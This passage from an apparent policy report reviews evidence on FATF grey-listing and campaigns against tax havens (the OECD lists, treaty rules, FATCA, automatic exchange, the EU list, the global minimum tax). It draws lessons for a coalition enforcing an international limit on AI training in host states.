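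In June 2026 FATF preliminarily concluded that Monaco had substantially completed the plan. An on-site assessment still had to confirm this, as Tanti reported in *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list* (2026). Experts use these visits to check that the reforms are working and that the government intends to keep them. FATF was still planning the visit on 11 September, according to Brodie's *Monaco reports major progress in anti-money laundering fight, FATF plans on-site visit* (2026). The plenary removed Monaco from the grey list on 30 October.

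Brodie's *Monaco finally exits FATF Grey List in major victory for Principality* (2026) lists the improvements that FATF credited. Monaco had cooperated more with other countries in tracing criminal assets, toughened its penalties for firms, given its financial intelligence and judicial authorities more resources, and made greater efforts to seize suspect assets. These improvements match most of the demands, but they mainly reflect how active the authorities were. They don't show how much laundered money still passes through Monaco, since an increase in seizures could mean either better policing or more dirty money to seize.

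Monaco is a rich state with a small administration to reform, yet it took 28 months to get off the list after being placed on it, and almost four years after the critical report. It must keep working with MONEYVAL, and on the day of its removal it was still on the European Union's separate list of high-risk countries. It can leave that list only after a formal decision by the European Commission.

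### The lists after October 2026

At the same plenary, FATF also removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and it added none. This cut the grey list from 22 countries to 18. The table lists the countries in FATF's June list, *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), without the four that were removed.

| List | Countries and territories | What FATF asks of other states |
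|---|---|---|
| Blacklist, with countermeasures | Iran, North Korea | Enhanced checks and restrictions on financial ties |
| Blacklist, without countermeasures | Myanmar | Enhanced checks in proportion to the risk |
| Grey list | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Yemen | Consideration of FATF's findings when assessing risk |

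Haiti and South Sudan are among the least developed countries, but FATF listed them before the 2024 criteria existed. FATF added four of the other countries in 2026: Kuwait and Papua New Guinea in February, and Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq in June.

Countries stay on the list for very different lengths of time. The dates in 品傳媒's *FATF啟動虛擬資產重點審查 2027年6月起公布結果、灰名單減至18國* (2026) show that Côte d'Ivoire spent two years on it, Bulgaria three and the Democratic Republic of the Congo four. Syria and Yemen have been on it far longer, partly because of war. FATF found in 2014 that both had substantially completed the technical part of their plans, but the fighting then prevented the visits it needed to confirm this.

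FATF has wide discretion when a country misses its deadlines. All ten of Vietnam's deadlines had passed by May 2025, yet in October 2026 FATF only expressed significant concern and said it would consider its next steps if Vietnam made no tangible improvement by the following plenary, in February 2027. It could move Vietnam to the blacklist, as it did with Myanmar in October 2022 after Myanmar missed its own deadlines. Myanmar now also faces a February 2027 deadline, after which FATF may consider countermeasures. Delay gives a slow government another chance to reform, but it also gives its allies time to argue for leniency.

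Russia is the clearest case of politics keeping a country off the lists. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine has repeatedly asked FATF to blacklist Russia, but Russia was on neither list after the October 2026 plenary. FATF decides by consensus, so a few members with close ties to a country can keep it off the lists, much as the United States or China could shield a haven under the draft AI treaty.

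## Whether FATF listing changes laws and what it costs the listed

Monaco left the grey list after passing new laws and stepping up enforcement, but one rich state's experience is not enough to establish what listing usually does. Researchers have compared larger groups of countries to see whether listed governments pass the laws FATF wants, whether anyone enforces them, and whether money leaves the country in the meantime. The evidence is much better on laws than on enforcement, and researchers still disagree about the money. An AI coalition would have to consider all three questions, because a government that fears a listing might pass a law on data centres but never inspect them.

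### Listed countries pass laws sooner

The main work on whether listing changes laws is by Julia Morse, a political scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Her 2019 paper, *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, studies the spread of laws that criminalize terrorist financing. She argues that banks use FATF's list to identify risky countries and move money away from them, and that governments then change their laws to get the money back. She expanded the argument in a 2022 book, *The Bankers' Blacklist*.

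Strong laws against terrorist financing spread unusually fast. In a talk about the book, Morse said that about 20 countries had them in 2009 and more than 100 did about six years later. FATF began publishing its current lists in February 2010. None of the countries it later listed had a strong law in 2009, compared with about 20% of those it never listed. Morse estimates that a listed country had an almost 100% chance of having a strong law 60 months later, while an unlisted country had a chance of about 25%.

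Morse also describes the difference by saying listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt a strong law. This makes sense as a difference in speed, but not in final shares, since 100% is only four times 25%. If 25% of unlisted countries pass such a law within 60 months, a group passing them at eight times the unlisted countries' monthly rate would reach about 90%.

FATF lists countries because their laws are weak, so listed countries have more room to improve than others. That could explain why they caught up with unlisted countries, but not why they overtook some of them, such as Germany and Brazil, which Morse found were much slower to adopt comprehensive laws. The gap between listed and unlisted countries may understate the list's effect, because some unlisted governments pass laws to avoid being added to it.

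It is harder to tell which part of the process leads governments to comply. A listed government cannot leave the list until it has carried out its action plan, so it might comply even if banks ignored the list. Morse found that the countries most dependent on cross-border banking complied soonest, which she takes as evidence that banks matter. She also found that local banking associations often alerted senior politicians who had barely heard of FATF. In the Philippines, remittance companies pushed for reform. Turkey changed its law only after FATF threatened to suspend its membership, a threat FATF cannot make against non-members.

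A law against financing terrorists is also fairly easy to pass, because few legitimate businesses lose money from it. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a law requiring owners to register large clusters. Morse's results give some reason to think that listing could get governments to pass such a law, but they are much weaker evidence that listing could make a government close a data centre that pays $165 million a year in tax.

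### Whether anyone enforces the laws

Governments find passing a law the easiest part of FATF's standards. Nershi (2024) reports in *Estimating Money Launderings Costs* that 96% of states comply or largely comply with the requirement to criminalize money laundering. Banks' checks on their customers are much weaker. Leaked records from HSBC's Swiss bank showed that its staff had helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities. The Panama Papers, leaked from a law firm, exposed banks and lawyers around the world who had routinely broken the rules.

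The political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants and emailed company-formation firms in more than 180 countries, asking for a company whose real owner would stay hidden. Under FATF's standards, the firms should have asked for proof of identity. Some of the emails, chosen at random, mentioned FATF's rules, but this made no significant difference to how many firms replied or how many followed the rules. Nershi notes that in field experiments of this kind, wealthy countries, including some that help to set the standards, were among the worst performers.

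The experiment shows that firms often ignore rules that their governments have formally accepted. It does not show whether listing improves enforcement, because the researchers did not compare the same firms before and after a listing. Nobody seems to have made that comparison well for a large group of countries.

The listing dates give a rough idea of how long reforms last. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank working paper (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), includes a table of them. According to that table, about half of the countries that left the list between 2010 and 2018 were back on it by early 2025. All four countries that FATF added in 2026 had been on it before.

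Some of these governments may have let their reforms lapse once FATF stopped monitoring them. But FATF's earlier reviews also dealt mainly with laws, while later ones graded results as well, so a country could return to the list without having become any worse. In either case, many governments satisfied FATF once without building a system that could pass the next review. A coalition that removed a haven from its list after a new law and a single inspection could expect the same problem.

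Better enforcement might still not reduce the crime. Morse reports that countries had fewer and less deadly terrorist attacks after adopting comprehensive laws, but she does not claim that the laws were the cause, since a government worried about terrorism takes many other measures at the same time. Even that comparison is impossible for money laundering, because nobody knows how much money is laundered. An AI coalition could measure its results somewhat more easily, since inspectors can count chips.

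### Estimates of how much money leaves

FATF does not ask banks to cut off grey-listed countries, so any loss of money comes mostly from private decisions. Morse's 2019 article has the best-known evidence that these decisions are costly. Using data from 2010 to 2015, she found that listing was associated with a fall of about 14% in cross-border bank liabilities, which are mostly loans between banks in different countries. For comparison, the median country's liabilities fell by about 10% between 2007 and 2009, during the global financial crisis.

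In 2024 two other political scientists repeated the analysis with the same data and got the same result, but noticed that it rested on 656 country-quarters, each covering one country for three months. Morse had included other economic figures, such as inflation, government debt and interest rates, to separate the effect of listing from other causes. Many countries do not publish all of these every quarter, and a standard regression drops any country-quarter with a missing figure. This removed 37 of the 47 listed countries.

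The replicators first removed the extra economic figures from the model but kept the same 656 observations. The estimated fall barely changed, so they could leave the figures out and add back the countries that lacked them, which raised the sample to 2,680 country-quarters. In this larger sample, the fall shrank to between 2% and 3% and was no longer statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it. Countries with complete statistics probably differ from the rest. They may have larger financial systems, for instance, and more foreign lending to lose.

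This is good evidence against a general fall of 14%, but weaker evidence that listing does no harm. The margin of error in the larger sample runs from a fall of about 6% to a rise of about 1%. That calculation is also flawed, because countries join the list at different times and it sometimes compares one listed country with another. The replicators again found no significant effect with a newer method that avoids this problem. But the margin of error was very wide, from a fall of about 35% to a rise of about 26%, and easily includes Morse's 14% fall. They also found no significant effect on foreign direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, or World Bank aid.

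Two IMF economists had meanwhile reported a much larger loss. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) covered 81 mostly emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017, 28 of which had been listed. With 2,842 possible explanatory variables, far too many for an ordinary regression, the economists used a machine-learning method called lasso to select the ones that best predicted either capital flows or listing. After accounting for these, they estimated that new money from abroad was lower by 7.6% of one quarter's GDP around the time of a listing. The loss was spread fairly evenly across direct investment, shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans and trade credit.

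The size of this estimate depends on the length of the window. The 7.6% is an average from three quarters before the listing to three quarters after. With one quarter on either side, the fall is 4.8%, and with four it is 8.2%. A longer window includes investors who leave early because they expect a listing, but it also includes the effects of any other trouble the country had in that period. Only about 0.7% of the observations are of grey-listing, so a few countries in crisis could have a large effect on the average. Kida and Paetzold tried to deal with this by adding artificial observations similar to the real ones. The result was robust to this change, but artificial observations contain no new information about listed countries.

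The newest estimates are smaller. Lagarda and Verastegui studied 86 countries, 45 of which had been listed. Like Kida and Paetzold, they compared flows around a listing with what other economic conditions would predict, and found that bank and capital inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. They also looked for a sudden change in the quarter when FATF published its decision, a stricter test because few other causes would start just then. On this test, bank inflows fell by 1.25% of quarterly GDP and capital inflows by 1.43%. When countries left the list, 40% to 70% of the lost inflows returned.

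Lagarda and Verastegui checked that the drop was real by moving each country's listing to a random date among FATF's other announcements, 500 times. The false dates produced effects close to zero, and the real effect was well outside the usual range for false dates, so the timing of FATF's announcements is unlikely to explain the result.

Other parts of the paper are less convincing. In one of its models, the effect on bank inflows becomes significant only after the economists add variables such as American interest rates. The model is already supposed to remove anything common to all countries in a quarter, including those rates, so adding them should change nothing. The added variables might have changed the result by changing which observations had complete data, which was also the problem with Morse's estimate. Lagarda and Verastegui did repeat their work on a common set of countries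 and dates, with similar but noisier results. The paper's figures for bank outflows are also inconsistent. At the publication date, two tables show them falling by 0.67% of quarterly GDP, while another table and the text show them rising by about 0.6%.

### Why the estimates conflict

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Morse measures bank liabilities, a total that builds up over years, while the two economic papers measure new money arriving each quarter. If a country's banks owe $2 billion abroad and new lending drops by $30 million for one quarter, the government might notice the missing loans, but the total would be only 1.5% lower, which is easy to miss among ordinary changes.

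The measured effect of a listing also depends on which months are compared. A country's poor review becomes known long before FATF lists it, and investors can leave in the meantime. If they do, comparing the months after listing with those just before will show little change. Counting the earlier months as part of the listing will show a larger fall, but the problems the reviewers found may have caused it, rather than FATF. Kida and Paetzold also found that inflows recovered within a few quarters, so an average over a listing of three or four years could hide a sharp but short drop.

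Listing also affects countries differently. Lagarda and Verastegui estimate that bank inflows fell by about 2.1% of quarterly GDP in emerging and developing countries and 0.9% in advanced ones. The fall was larger in countries with more trade and fewer restrictions on capital. Samples with different mixes of countries would produce different averages even if every calculation were right.

Listing seems most likely to cause a modest fall in new money, around 1% or 2% of quarterly GDP. Kida and Paetzold describe an earlier study of SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks, in which listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments from abroad but sent about as many as before. That study counted payments but did not measure their value, so it is better evidence that less money comes in than of how much less.

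### Whether fear of the list is enough

Many governments hurry to get off the list even though the harm appears small. The 2024 replication explains this by calling the list a "rational myth": governments reform because they believe listing causes serious financial harm, and since they all act on this belief, nobody has much reason to check it.

The replicators interviewed people who help banks screen customers, and learned why banks might pay little attention to FATF's lists. A large bank has to consult dozens or even hundreds of lists, which often disagree. It can also buy detailed information about individual customers, which is more useful than a judgement about a whole country. One standard questionnaire, written by a group of global banks, has 107 questions about a customer bank. Nine mention FATF, but none is about its lists. The replicators did only about seven interviews, though,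 mostly with people at Western firms that sell screening services and have an interest in making official lists look crude.

Fourteen countries joined and left the list twice between 2010 and early 2025, according to dates collected by Lagarda and Verastegui. Their stays averaged 40 months the first time and 34 the second. Eight left sooner the second time and six took longer. These figures are a rough test of whether governments fear the list only because they misunderstand it. If they did, a country listed again would know how little happened the first time and should take longer to reform.

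This gives no sign that governments fear listing less the second time. The evidence is weak because it omits countries still on the list for a second time, which are likely to be the slow ones to get off it. Governments may also have become better at dealing with FATF without being any more or less afraid of it.

A better explanation than a simple mistake is that governments may fear a harsher listing. According to Morse, foreign bank lending in the Philippines changed little when the country was first listed, but dropped sharply as the listing went on and FATF threatened a harsher one. A government that reforms at the first stage never suffers the second, so the data contain few cases of the harm it was trying to avoid. The countries with the most to lose may also reform during the observation period and never appear on the list. The average loss among listed countries would then understate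 the threatened harm.

This fear depends on FATF's record. Governments have seen FATF call for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and they know that the United States and the European Union support FATF. A new AI list would have no such record, and the first few governments on it would find out whether being listed had consequences. If it had none, later threats would be less believable. A coalition would therefore do well to have a real penalty ready before publishing its first list.

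### The penalty compared with the hosting gain

By comparison, the 100-megawatt data centre described earlier would, if foreign-owned, leave about $224 million a year in the host country, or $59 million if the government did not tax its profits. Suppose that the host's economy is $10 billion a year, or $2.5 billion a quarter, and that an AI listing did as much damage as a FATF one. That assumption is generous, because there is no evidence that an AI listing would do that much.

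A fall in inflows of 2.6% of quarterly GDP would then be $65 million in one quarter. If it lasted a year, the country would receive $260 million less, slightly more than the site brings in. Lagarda and Verastegui give lower annual figures, between 0.65% and 1.1% of GDP, or $65 million to $110 million, even though these include money leaving the country. They appear to divide one quarter's loss by a whole year's GDP.

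The country loses less income than it loses in inflows, because most of this money would have come as loans it had to repay or as investments whose profits went to foreigners. It loses only what it would have gained from using the money, such as wages, tax and any profit left after paying the investors. The last column of the table assumes, only for the comparison, that this gain is 5 cents a year for each dollar.

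| Estimate of the fall in inflows | Missing inflows in one quarter, $ million | Missing inflows over a year, $ million | Income lost per year, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagarda and Verastegui, low (1.3% of quarterly GDP) | 33 | 130 | 7 |
| Lagarda and Verastegui, high (2.6%) | 65 | 260 | 13 |
| Kida and Paetzold (7.6%) | 190 | 760 | 38 |

Even on the largest estimate, listing would cost the country less than the data centre earns without any tax. If the 2024 replication is right, the cost might be close to zero. The loss would grow if the listing lasted several years, because each year's missing investment would add to the last, and some of the loss would continue after the country was removed from the list. Still, a government that looked only at these numbers would keep the data centre.

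The result could change for a country that needs new foreign loans to repay old ones. If the loans stop, firms may close and the currency may fall, and each missing dollar could cost the country far more than 5 cents. At 50 cents per missing dollar, Kida and Paetzold's estimate would mean a loss of $380 million a year, well above the $224 million gain. Lagarda and Verastegui's high estimate would mean a loss of $130 million a year, which exceeds the gain from an untaxed site but not from a taxed one.

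The damage from a listing grows with the size of the whole economy, while the income from a data centre depends on the site. At 5 cents per dollar and a 2.6% fall, the yearly loss would reach the $224 million gain only in an economy of about $170 billion or more. Listing should therefore be a stronger deterrent for a medium-sized country with many other businesses to protect than for a very small one that could live largely off a single site.

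The losses from a listing also fall largely on banks and importers, who may gain nothing from the data centre. In Morse's account, the banks then press the government to reform. A small haven with few banks of its own, or with a leader who doesn't need their support, would face much less of this pressure.

### What an AI list would lack

FATF can rely on banks because the law makes them responsible for checking their customers. Morse traces this responsibility to the American Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. Banks must look more closely at risky customers, but FATF's standards leave them to decide who is risky. The list gives them an easy answer that they can defend to a regulator. Banks can be fined for getting this wrong. Fines for failures in money-laundering controls came to nearly $2 billion in 2021. Standard Chartered, a British bank, was fined $1.1 billion for such failures and for breaking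 sanctions.

Much of the reaction to a listing is automatic and doesn't depend on anyone at a bank caring about FATF's aims. Lagarda and Verastegui explain that many banks build official country ratings into their payment software and update them when FATF publishes a new list. A payment that used to go straight through may then stop until an employee checks it, which takes time and costs money.

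No comparable group of companies would enforce an AI list. Thousands of banks have to assess the risk of money laundering, but none has a general duty to check whether a customer's country hosts unsupervised AI training. A bank that kept lending to a listed AI haven would face no fine, and it might consider the country a better credit risk than before if a data centre there paid its bills on time.

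The coalition's members could pass laws imposing such a duty on their own banks, insurers and technology companies. They would also need regulators to check that the companies obeyed and fines large enough to worry them. The money-laundering rules took decades to reach that point, and the experiment with anonymous companies showed that many firms still ignore them.

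## What the campaigns against tax havens achieved

Governments fighting tax evasion have had to deal with small states that earned money by helping foreigners avoid other countries' rules, and an AI coalition would face much the same problem. Since 1998 these governments have tried naming the havens, threatening them with sanctions, penalising foreign banks and taxing the companies that shift profits abroad. Political conditions were different for each attempt, so comparisons between them are rough, but the results differ enough to make the comparisons useful.

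### The OECD list of 2000

The first campaign came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries that normally works by research and consensus. In a 1998 report, it defined a tax haven as a place that had little or no tax on mobile financial business and that also had opaque rules, refused to share information with foreign tax authorities, or let companies register without doing any real business there. Luxembourg and Switzerland, two members with strict bank secrecy, abstained from approving the report.

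The OECD then reviewed 47 places. Six did not meet the definition, and six others, including Bermuda and the Cayman Islands, stayed off the list by promising reforms in advance. The OECD's *Towards Global Tax Co-operation* (2000) named the remaining 35. They had until 31 July 2001 to promise publicly to stop their harmful practices by the end of 2005. Any that refused would go on a second list, and OECD members might then impose penalties together, such as extra taxes on payments to the haven or more audits of people who did business there.

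The same report identified 47 potentially harmful tax arrangements in the OECD's own member countries. Members had until April 2003 to fix theirs, so a small island could face penalties almost two years before a member with similar rules.

The United States supported the list at first. The listed governments, many of them current or former British colonies, used Commonwealth meetings to organise against it, and in March 2001 they formed their own international organisation. Sullivan (2007), in *Lessons From the Last War on Tax Havens*, describes how a new lobby group in Washington won over conservatives who opposed high taxes. The Congressional Black Caucus objected because it feared for the economies of poor Caribbean neighbours. On 10 May 2001 Paul O'Neill, Treasury Secretary in the new Bush administration, withdrew American support for much of the project.

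O'Neill explained his reasons that July in *Statement of Paul H. O'Neill Before the Senate Committee On Governmental Affairs*. He said the United States still wanted other countries to provide information about suspected tax evaders, but did not want to interfere in how they designed their tax systems. He also said it was unfair to give havens and OECD members different deadlines. By then the OECD had agreed not to penalise havens earlier than comparable members. It had also dropped the test of whether companies did real business in a haven, and moved the deadline to 30 November.

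Sullivan thinks another concession, the "Isle of Man clause", did more damage. It let a haven leave the list by promising reforms that would take effect only when every other listed haven and every OECD member had promised the same. Luxembourg and Switzerland had not agreed, so the promise did not yet require any reforms. The havens later extended the condition to competitors such as Hong Kong and Singapore.

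By 2007, 33 havens had promised to exchange information. If each had signed an agreement with all 30 OECD members, there would have been 990 agreements, but Sullivan counted only about 15. Meanwhile, deposits in the Cayman Islands had tripled.

### How small states won the argument

J. C. Sharman's *Havens in a Storm* (2018, first published in 2006) gives the best-known explanation of this defeat, based on fieldwork and interviews in 22 countries. Sharman argues that accepted norms limited what large states could do to small ones, so the two sides fought mainly through public argument. The OECD tried to damage the havens' reputations, and the havens attacked the OECD's reputation in return.

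The listed havens had good grounds for criticising the OECD. It usually promoted free competition, but was now trying to restrict competition over tax. It usually made rules by consensus, but the listed states had no say in the standards used to judge them. Two of its members were well-known havens. Some of the listed states had entered offshore finance on the advice of richer countries. British administrators, for example, had encouraged it in Vanuatu while the territory was still partly under British rule. In Sharman's account, the havens persuaded an international audience that the OECD was a hypocritical bully, and the OECD could not continue its campaign without damaging its standing.

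O'Neill's testimony supports this account, since he used the havens' complaint about deadlines to justify changing American policy. The Commonwealth's secretary-general also said the OECD had "gone too far too fast", according to Accountancy Age's *OECD pledges to continue with crackdown*. But O'Neill already favoured tax competition, and the lobbying in Washington might have succeeded without any international audience.

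Eight years later, the havens could still complain of unfairness, yet they gave way within days. Such complaints may therefore work mainly when a powerful government already wants a reason to withdraw. An AI coalition could remove that reason by holding its own members to the same rules and deadlines as outsiders. It should also avoid a clause like the Isle of Man's, which would let every host wait for the slowest one.

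### The twelve-treaty rule of 2009

The financial crisis left rich governments short of money and much less patient with tax evasion. At a summit in April 2009, the G20 threatened economic sanctions against uncooperative havens. The OECD listed 42 havens and required each to sign at least 12 treaties promising to share bank information. All of them agreed within five days, and the G20 declared that the era of bank secrecy was over.

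Havens signed more than 300 treaties between the summit and the end of 2009, according to Johannesen and Zucman's *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (2014). But the rule did not specify which countries the treaties had to be with, and almost a third of those signed in 2009 were with other havens. A treaty between Jersey and the British Virgin Islands does not help a German tax inspector. Even 12 treaties with useful partners would leave most of the world's 220 or so countries and territories uncovered.

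The treaties were also weak, because a haven would answer only if a tax authority named a particular taxpayer and gave good reason to suspect evasion. This was difficult because the evidence was often in the bank records the authority was requesting. Between 2006 and 2010 the United States made only 894 requests under more than 80 treaties, although a single Swiss bank had admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. At that rate, requesting information on that bank's clients alone would have taken over a century.

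Paper compliance of this kind is predictable when compliance is judged by the number of signatures. The havens could provide as many signatures as the G20 had asked for and still keep most of their business, and the G20 could announce a success.

### Where the deposits went

Johannesen and Zucman tested the treaties' effects with confidential data that the Bank for International Settlements collects from banks around the world. The data covered the deposits that residents of each country held in each of 13 havens, every quarter from late 2003 to mid-2011. The two economists could therefore compare, for example, the change in French deposits in Switzerland after a French-Swiss treaty with the change in deposits between pairs of countries that had no treaty.

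A treaty reduced the deposits it covered by about 11%, even though the treaties rarely led to an exchange of information. Some of the money belonged to companies that had no reason to react, so the effect on tax evaders was probably larger. If evaders owned half the deposits, as the economists assume, they moved about 22% of their money.

Most of the money seems to have gone to other havens. Total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion between 2007 and 2011. When a country signed a treaty with one haven, its residents' deposits rose in havens that had no treaty with it, but not in havens that did. A treaty with a haven that held 10% of a country's offshore deposits raised the country's deposits in each other haven by 1.2% on average.

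These estimates are consistent with each other. Suppose French residents have $100 offshore, of which $10 is in Switzerland. If France signs a treaty with Switzerland, the $10 falls by 11%, or $1.10, and the other $90 grows by 1.2%, or $1.08. Almost all the money that left Switzerland is still offshore.

The havens that cooperated least gained the most deposits. Deposits grew by 60% in Cyprus, which signed two treaties that met the OECD's standard, and fell by 15% in Guernsey, which signed 19. The two islands could differ for other reasons, but the pattern also held in the larger comparison. To check that the cooperative havens were not simply in decline, Johannesen and Zucman repeated the calculation with deposits that banks held with one another, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion, and found that the treaties had no effect on them.

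One French case shows the reasoning behind such a move. After France and Switzerland amended their treaty in August 2009, somebody secretly recorded one of France's richest people discussing two undeclared Swiss accounts, worth $160 million, with a wealth manager. The manager thought it too risky to leave the money in Switzerland or bring it home, and suggested Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to share information with France. The money returned to France only after the recordings became public.

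Almost a quarter of haven deposits officially belonged to owners in other havens, often shell companies that hid the real owner. Treaties may have had a much stronger effect on this money, but the study could not measure it because the data don't identify the real owners. Some evaders could also have responded to the treaties by leaving their money in place and starting to pay tax, but Johannesen and Zucman found no sign of this in Switzerland. In 2011 French residents declared only about 10% of the interest they earned there.

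### FATCA and the threat to banks

In 2010 the United States tried a different approach with the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which requires foreign banks to find their American customers and report their accounts to the American tax authority. If a bank refuses, anyone paying it income from the United States must withhold 30% as tax. A foreign bank that earns $40 million a year in interest on American bonds would lose $12 million a year by refusing, even if it had only a handful of American customers.

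The penalty applies regardless of the reputation of the bank's home country. It also changes what a haven's banks want from their government, because the secrecy laws that had helped them attract customers could now stop them from reporting and so expose them to the tax. The United States negotiated with other governments between 2012 and 2014, and received the first reports in 2015. Almost all financial institutions agreed to take part, according to *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World* (Boas, Johannesen and colleagues, 2026).

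Near-universal participation does not prove that the reports are complete. But this law differed from the earlier campaigns because a bank could not satisfy it by having its government sign treaties with other havens. The threat was believable because most international banks need American markets. Banks would probably have ignored the same law from a small country.

### Automatic exchange among tax authorities

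The G20 adopted automatic reporting as a global standard in September 2013, and the OECD worked out the details the following year. Under the Common Reporting Standard, banks identify customers who live abroad and report their balances and income every year. The bank's government passes the reports to the customer's home country, which no longer has to suspect someone before it can get this information. Exchanges began in 2017. More than 100 countries and territories now take part, including all the large offshore centres, but the United States kept its own system.

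The best estimate of the effect comes from Denmark. Boas and colleagues matched about 650,000 foreign account reports a year to Danish records of income, wealth and international payments. They estimate that automatic exchange made the country's offshore tax gap, the tax that residents fail to pay on wealth abroad, about 70% smaller than it would otherwise have been.

This figure has three parts. Danes brought home about 40% of the wealth that would have stayed hidden, and they now declare another 20%. The third part, 10%, is still undeclared, but it appears in the bank reports, so the authorities could collect the tax with more audits. The first two parts, about 60% together, come from taxpayers changing their own behaviour.

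To measure the money returning from tax havens to Denmark, the researchers compared transfers that people made from their own accounts with payments from somebody else. In an earlier summary, *The Compliance Effects of Automatic Information Exchange*, Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2024) report that transfers from people's own accounts rose relative to the other payments from 2013, when the G20 announced its plan. Much of the response thus came before any tax office had received a report. People apparently expected the new system to work, and they could no longer move their money to a big financial centre that was staying out of it.

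The system still has large gaps. Boas and colleagues looked at Danes who had transferred money to or from their own accounts abroad. In close to 30% of cases, the Danish authorities had no report of the account. A haven's regulator has little reason to look for missing reports, since any extra tax goes to another country. An OECD review found that 36% of 101 jurisdictions did not fully comply.

Denmark also has a well-funded tax authority, and poorer countries may gain much less. Global estimates are less precise, but they also suggest that offshore evasion has fallen, by a factor of about three in ten years according to the EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024*. However, Parrinello, in *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?*, estimates that havens report about 40% less wealth than they hold. Boas, Collin and colleagues, in *Did Automatic Exchange of Information End Bank Secrecy?*,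 estimate that the reports cover between 38% and 93% of offshore wealth, depending on the country.

Some wealth has moved into assets the standard does not cover. Parrinello notes that some people bought property before reporting began, because banks report financial accounts but not houses. Closing nearly every haven stopped much of the movement between countries, but evaders could still switch to other kinds of assets.

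### The European Union's list

The European Union (EU) revived the use of blacklists in December 2017, after screening 92 countries. Its list covers countries outside the EU that fail its standards on sharing tax information, fair tax competition and international rules against shifting profits. Many governments promised changes to avoid the blacklist or get off it. By March 2019 the EU had removed 25 countries and had another 34 on a separate list for those that had promised reforms.

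The penalties came later. Since 2021, each EU country has had to apply at least one of four tax measures against blacklisted places. For example, it can stop companies from deducting payments to those places from their taxable profit, or charge higher taxes on interest and royalties sent there. Some other governments, including Argentina's, have their own penalties for uncooperative tax jurisdictions.

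The EU's February 2026 blacklist had ten names, including Russia, Vanuatu and three American territories. Panama and Vietnam left it in October after reforms. These removals show that governments respond to the list, but not how much tax anyone recovered. A country can also stay off the list for some time by promising to change its laws. Each EU country chooses its own penalty, so a company may be able to reduce the cost by sending payments through the one with the mildest measures.

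### The global minimum tax and its American exception

The global minimum tax, agreed in 2021, aims to make large companies pay at least 15% on their profits, including profits they book in low-tax countries. The design works even if a haven keeps its low rate.

Suppose a French company earns $100 million in a haven that taxes profit at 5%. The haven collects $5 million, and France can collect another $10 million to bring the total to 15%. If France does not, other countries where the company operates can. Leaving aside an allowance for local staff and buildings, the company pays $15 million in any case. The haven can therefore raise its own rate to 15% without becoming less attractive to the company, and keep the $10 million that would otherwise go to another government.

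The global minimum tax's backup system changes the haven's interests without a public list or an inspection, but it depends on other governments being willing to collect. In June 2025 the G7 agreed to exclude American companies from this system, and in January 2026 the 147-country partnership behind the tax adopted the exemption. According to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026), the official reason is that American law already taxes domestic and foreign profits heavily enough. Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax* (2026) describes the deal, which the Trump administration had demanded, as a major win for American companies.

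The exemption applies to financial years starting on or after 1 January 2026. American companies must still pay any minimum tax that a host country charges on profits earned there (EY, 2026), so a haven that already has such a tax can keep the revenue. But if the haven cut the rate for an American company, no third country could collect the difference under the minimum tax rules, and only American law would limit the company's gain. The haven therefore has less reason to keep its tax than before the exemption.

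Milin and Georges (2026), in *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, still prefer this compromise to abandoning the tax. That seems reasonable, since a 15% tax on European and Asian companies is worth having even if American companies follow different rules. A similar exemption would be far more damaging to a limit on AI training, because American companies run a large share of the data centres abroad and an exempt company could do the training the agreement was meant to prevent.

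### What carries over to compute

A campaign against AI havens would face almost the same danger of compliance only on paper. If a coalition removed a host from its list for signing 12 inspection agreements, the host could sign them with other hosts that had no wish to inspect anything. A register of computing clusters could be just as meaningless unless inspectors counted the chips.

A depositor can move money with a single instruction, but a large data centre takes almost two years to open even in the United Arab Emirates. A state that already hosts one would therefore have less reason than Guernsey had to fear that its business would leave as soon as it cooperated. The coalition would also have more time to approach the next likely host.

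Customers can move their work abroad by renting chips there, as Alibaba and ByteDance did in Southeast Asia, and this is much faster than moving a data center. Small clusters can move too. The 1,600 chips needed to complete a forbidden training run in a week would fill about 200 ordinary eight-chip servers, which could fit on one large cargo aircraft. A treaty that covered only some countries would probably displace rented work and small clusters first, and then influence where companies built their next large sites.

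A coalition enforcing an AI treaty could also tolerate much less leakage than one fighting tax havens. Closing 70% of the tax gap is an excellent result, because each recovered dollar is useful whether or not the authorities find the next one. A training limit that covers 70% of the world's chips might prevent very little if developers can move their forbidden runs to the other 30%. It could still delay developers or raise their costs, particularly if the uncovered chips were scattered or already in use. But a result like Denmark's would not be good enough, and the coalition would need to bring in the likely hosts at roughly the same time.

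Penalties on firms look more promising than shaming states, at least against commercial data centres. An operator that expects to stay in business needs new chips, repairs and foreign customers, much as a bank needs access to American markets. The coalition could require the operator to report any customer that rents enough chips for long enough to exceed the training limit. The operator would know how many chips the customer had rented and for how long, even if it did not know what the customer was computing.

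FATCA's success would be harder to repeat with a secret cluster. A bank loses money every year it stays outside the system, but a threat to cut off future supplies would have little effect on a developer who already had the chips, planned a single training run and had no other business to lose.

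## Defining an AI haven and reviewing states against the definition

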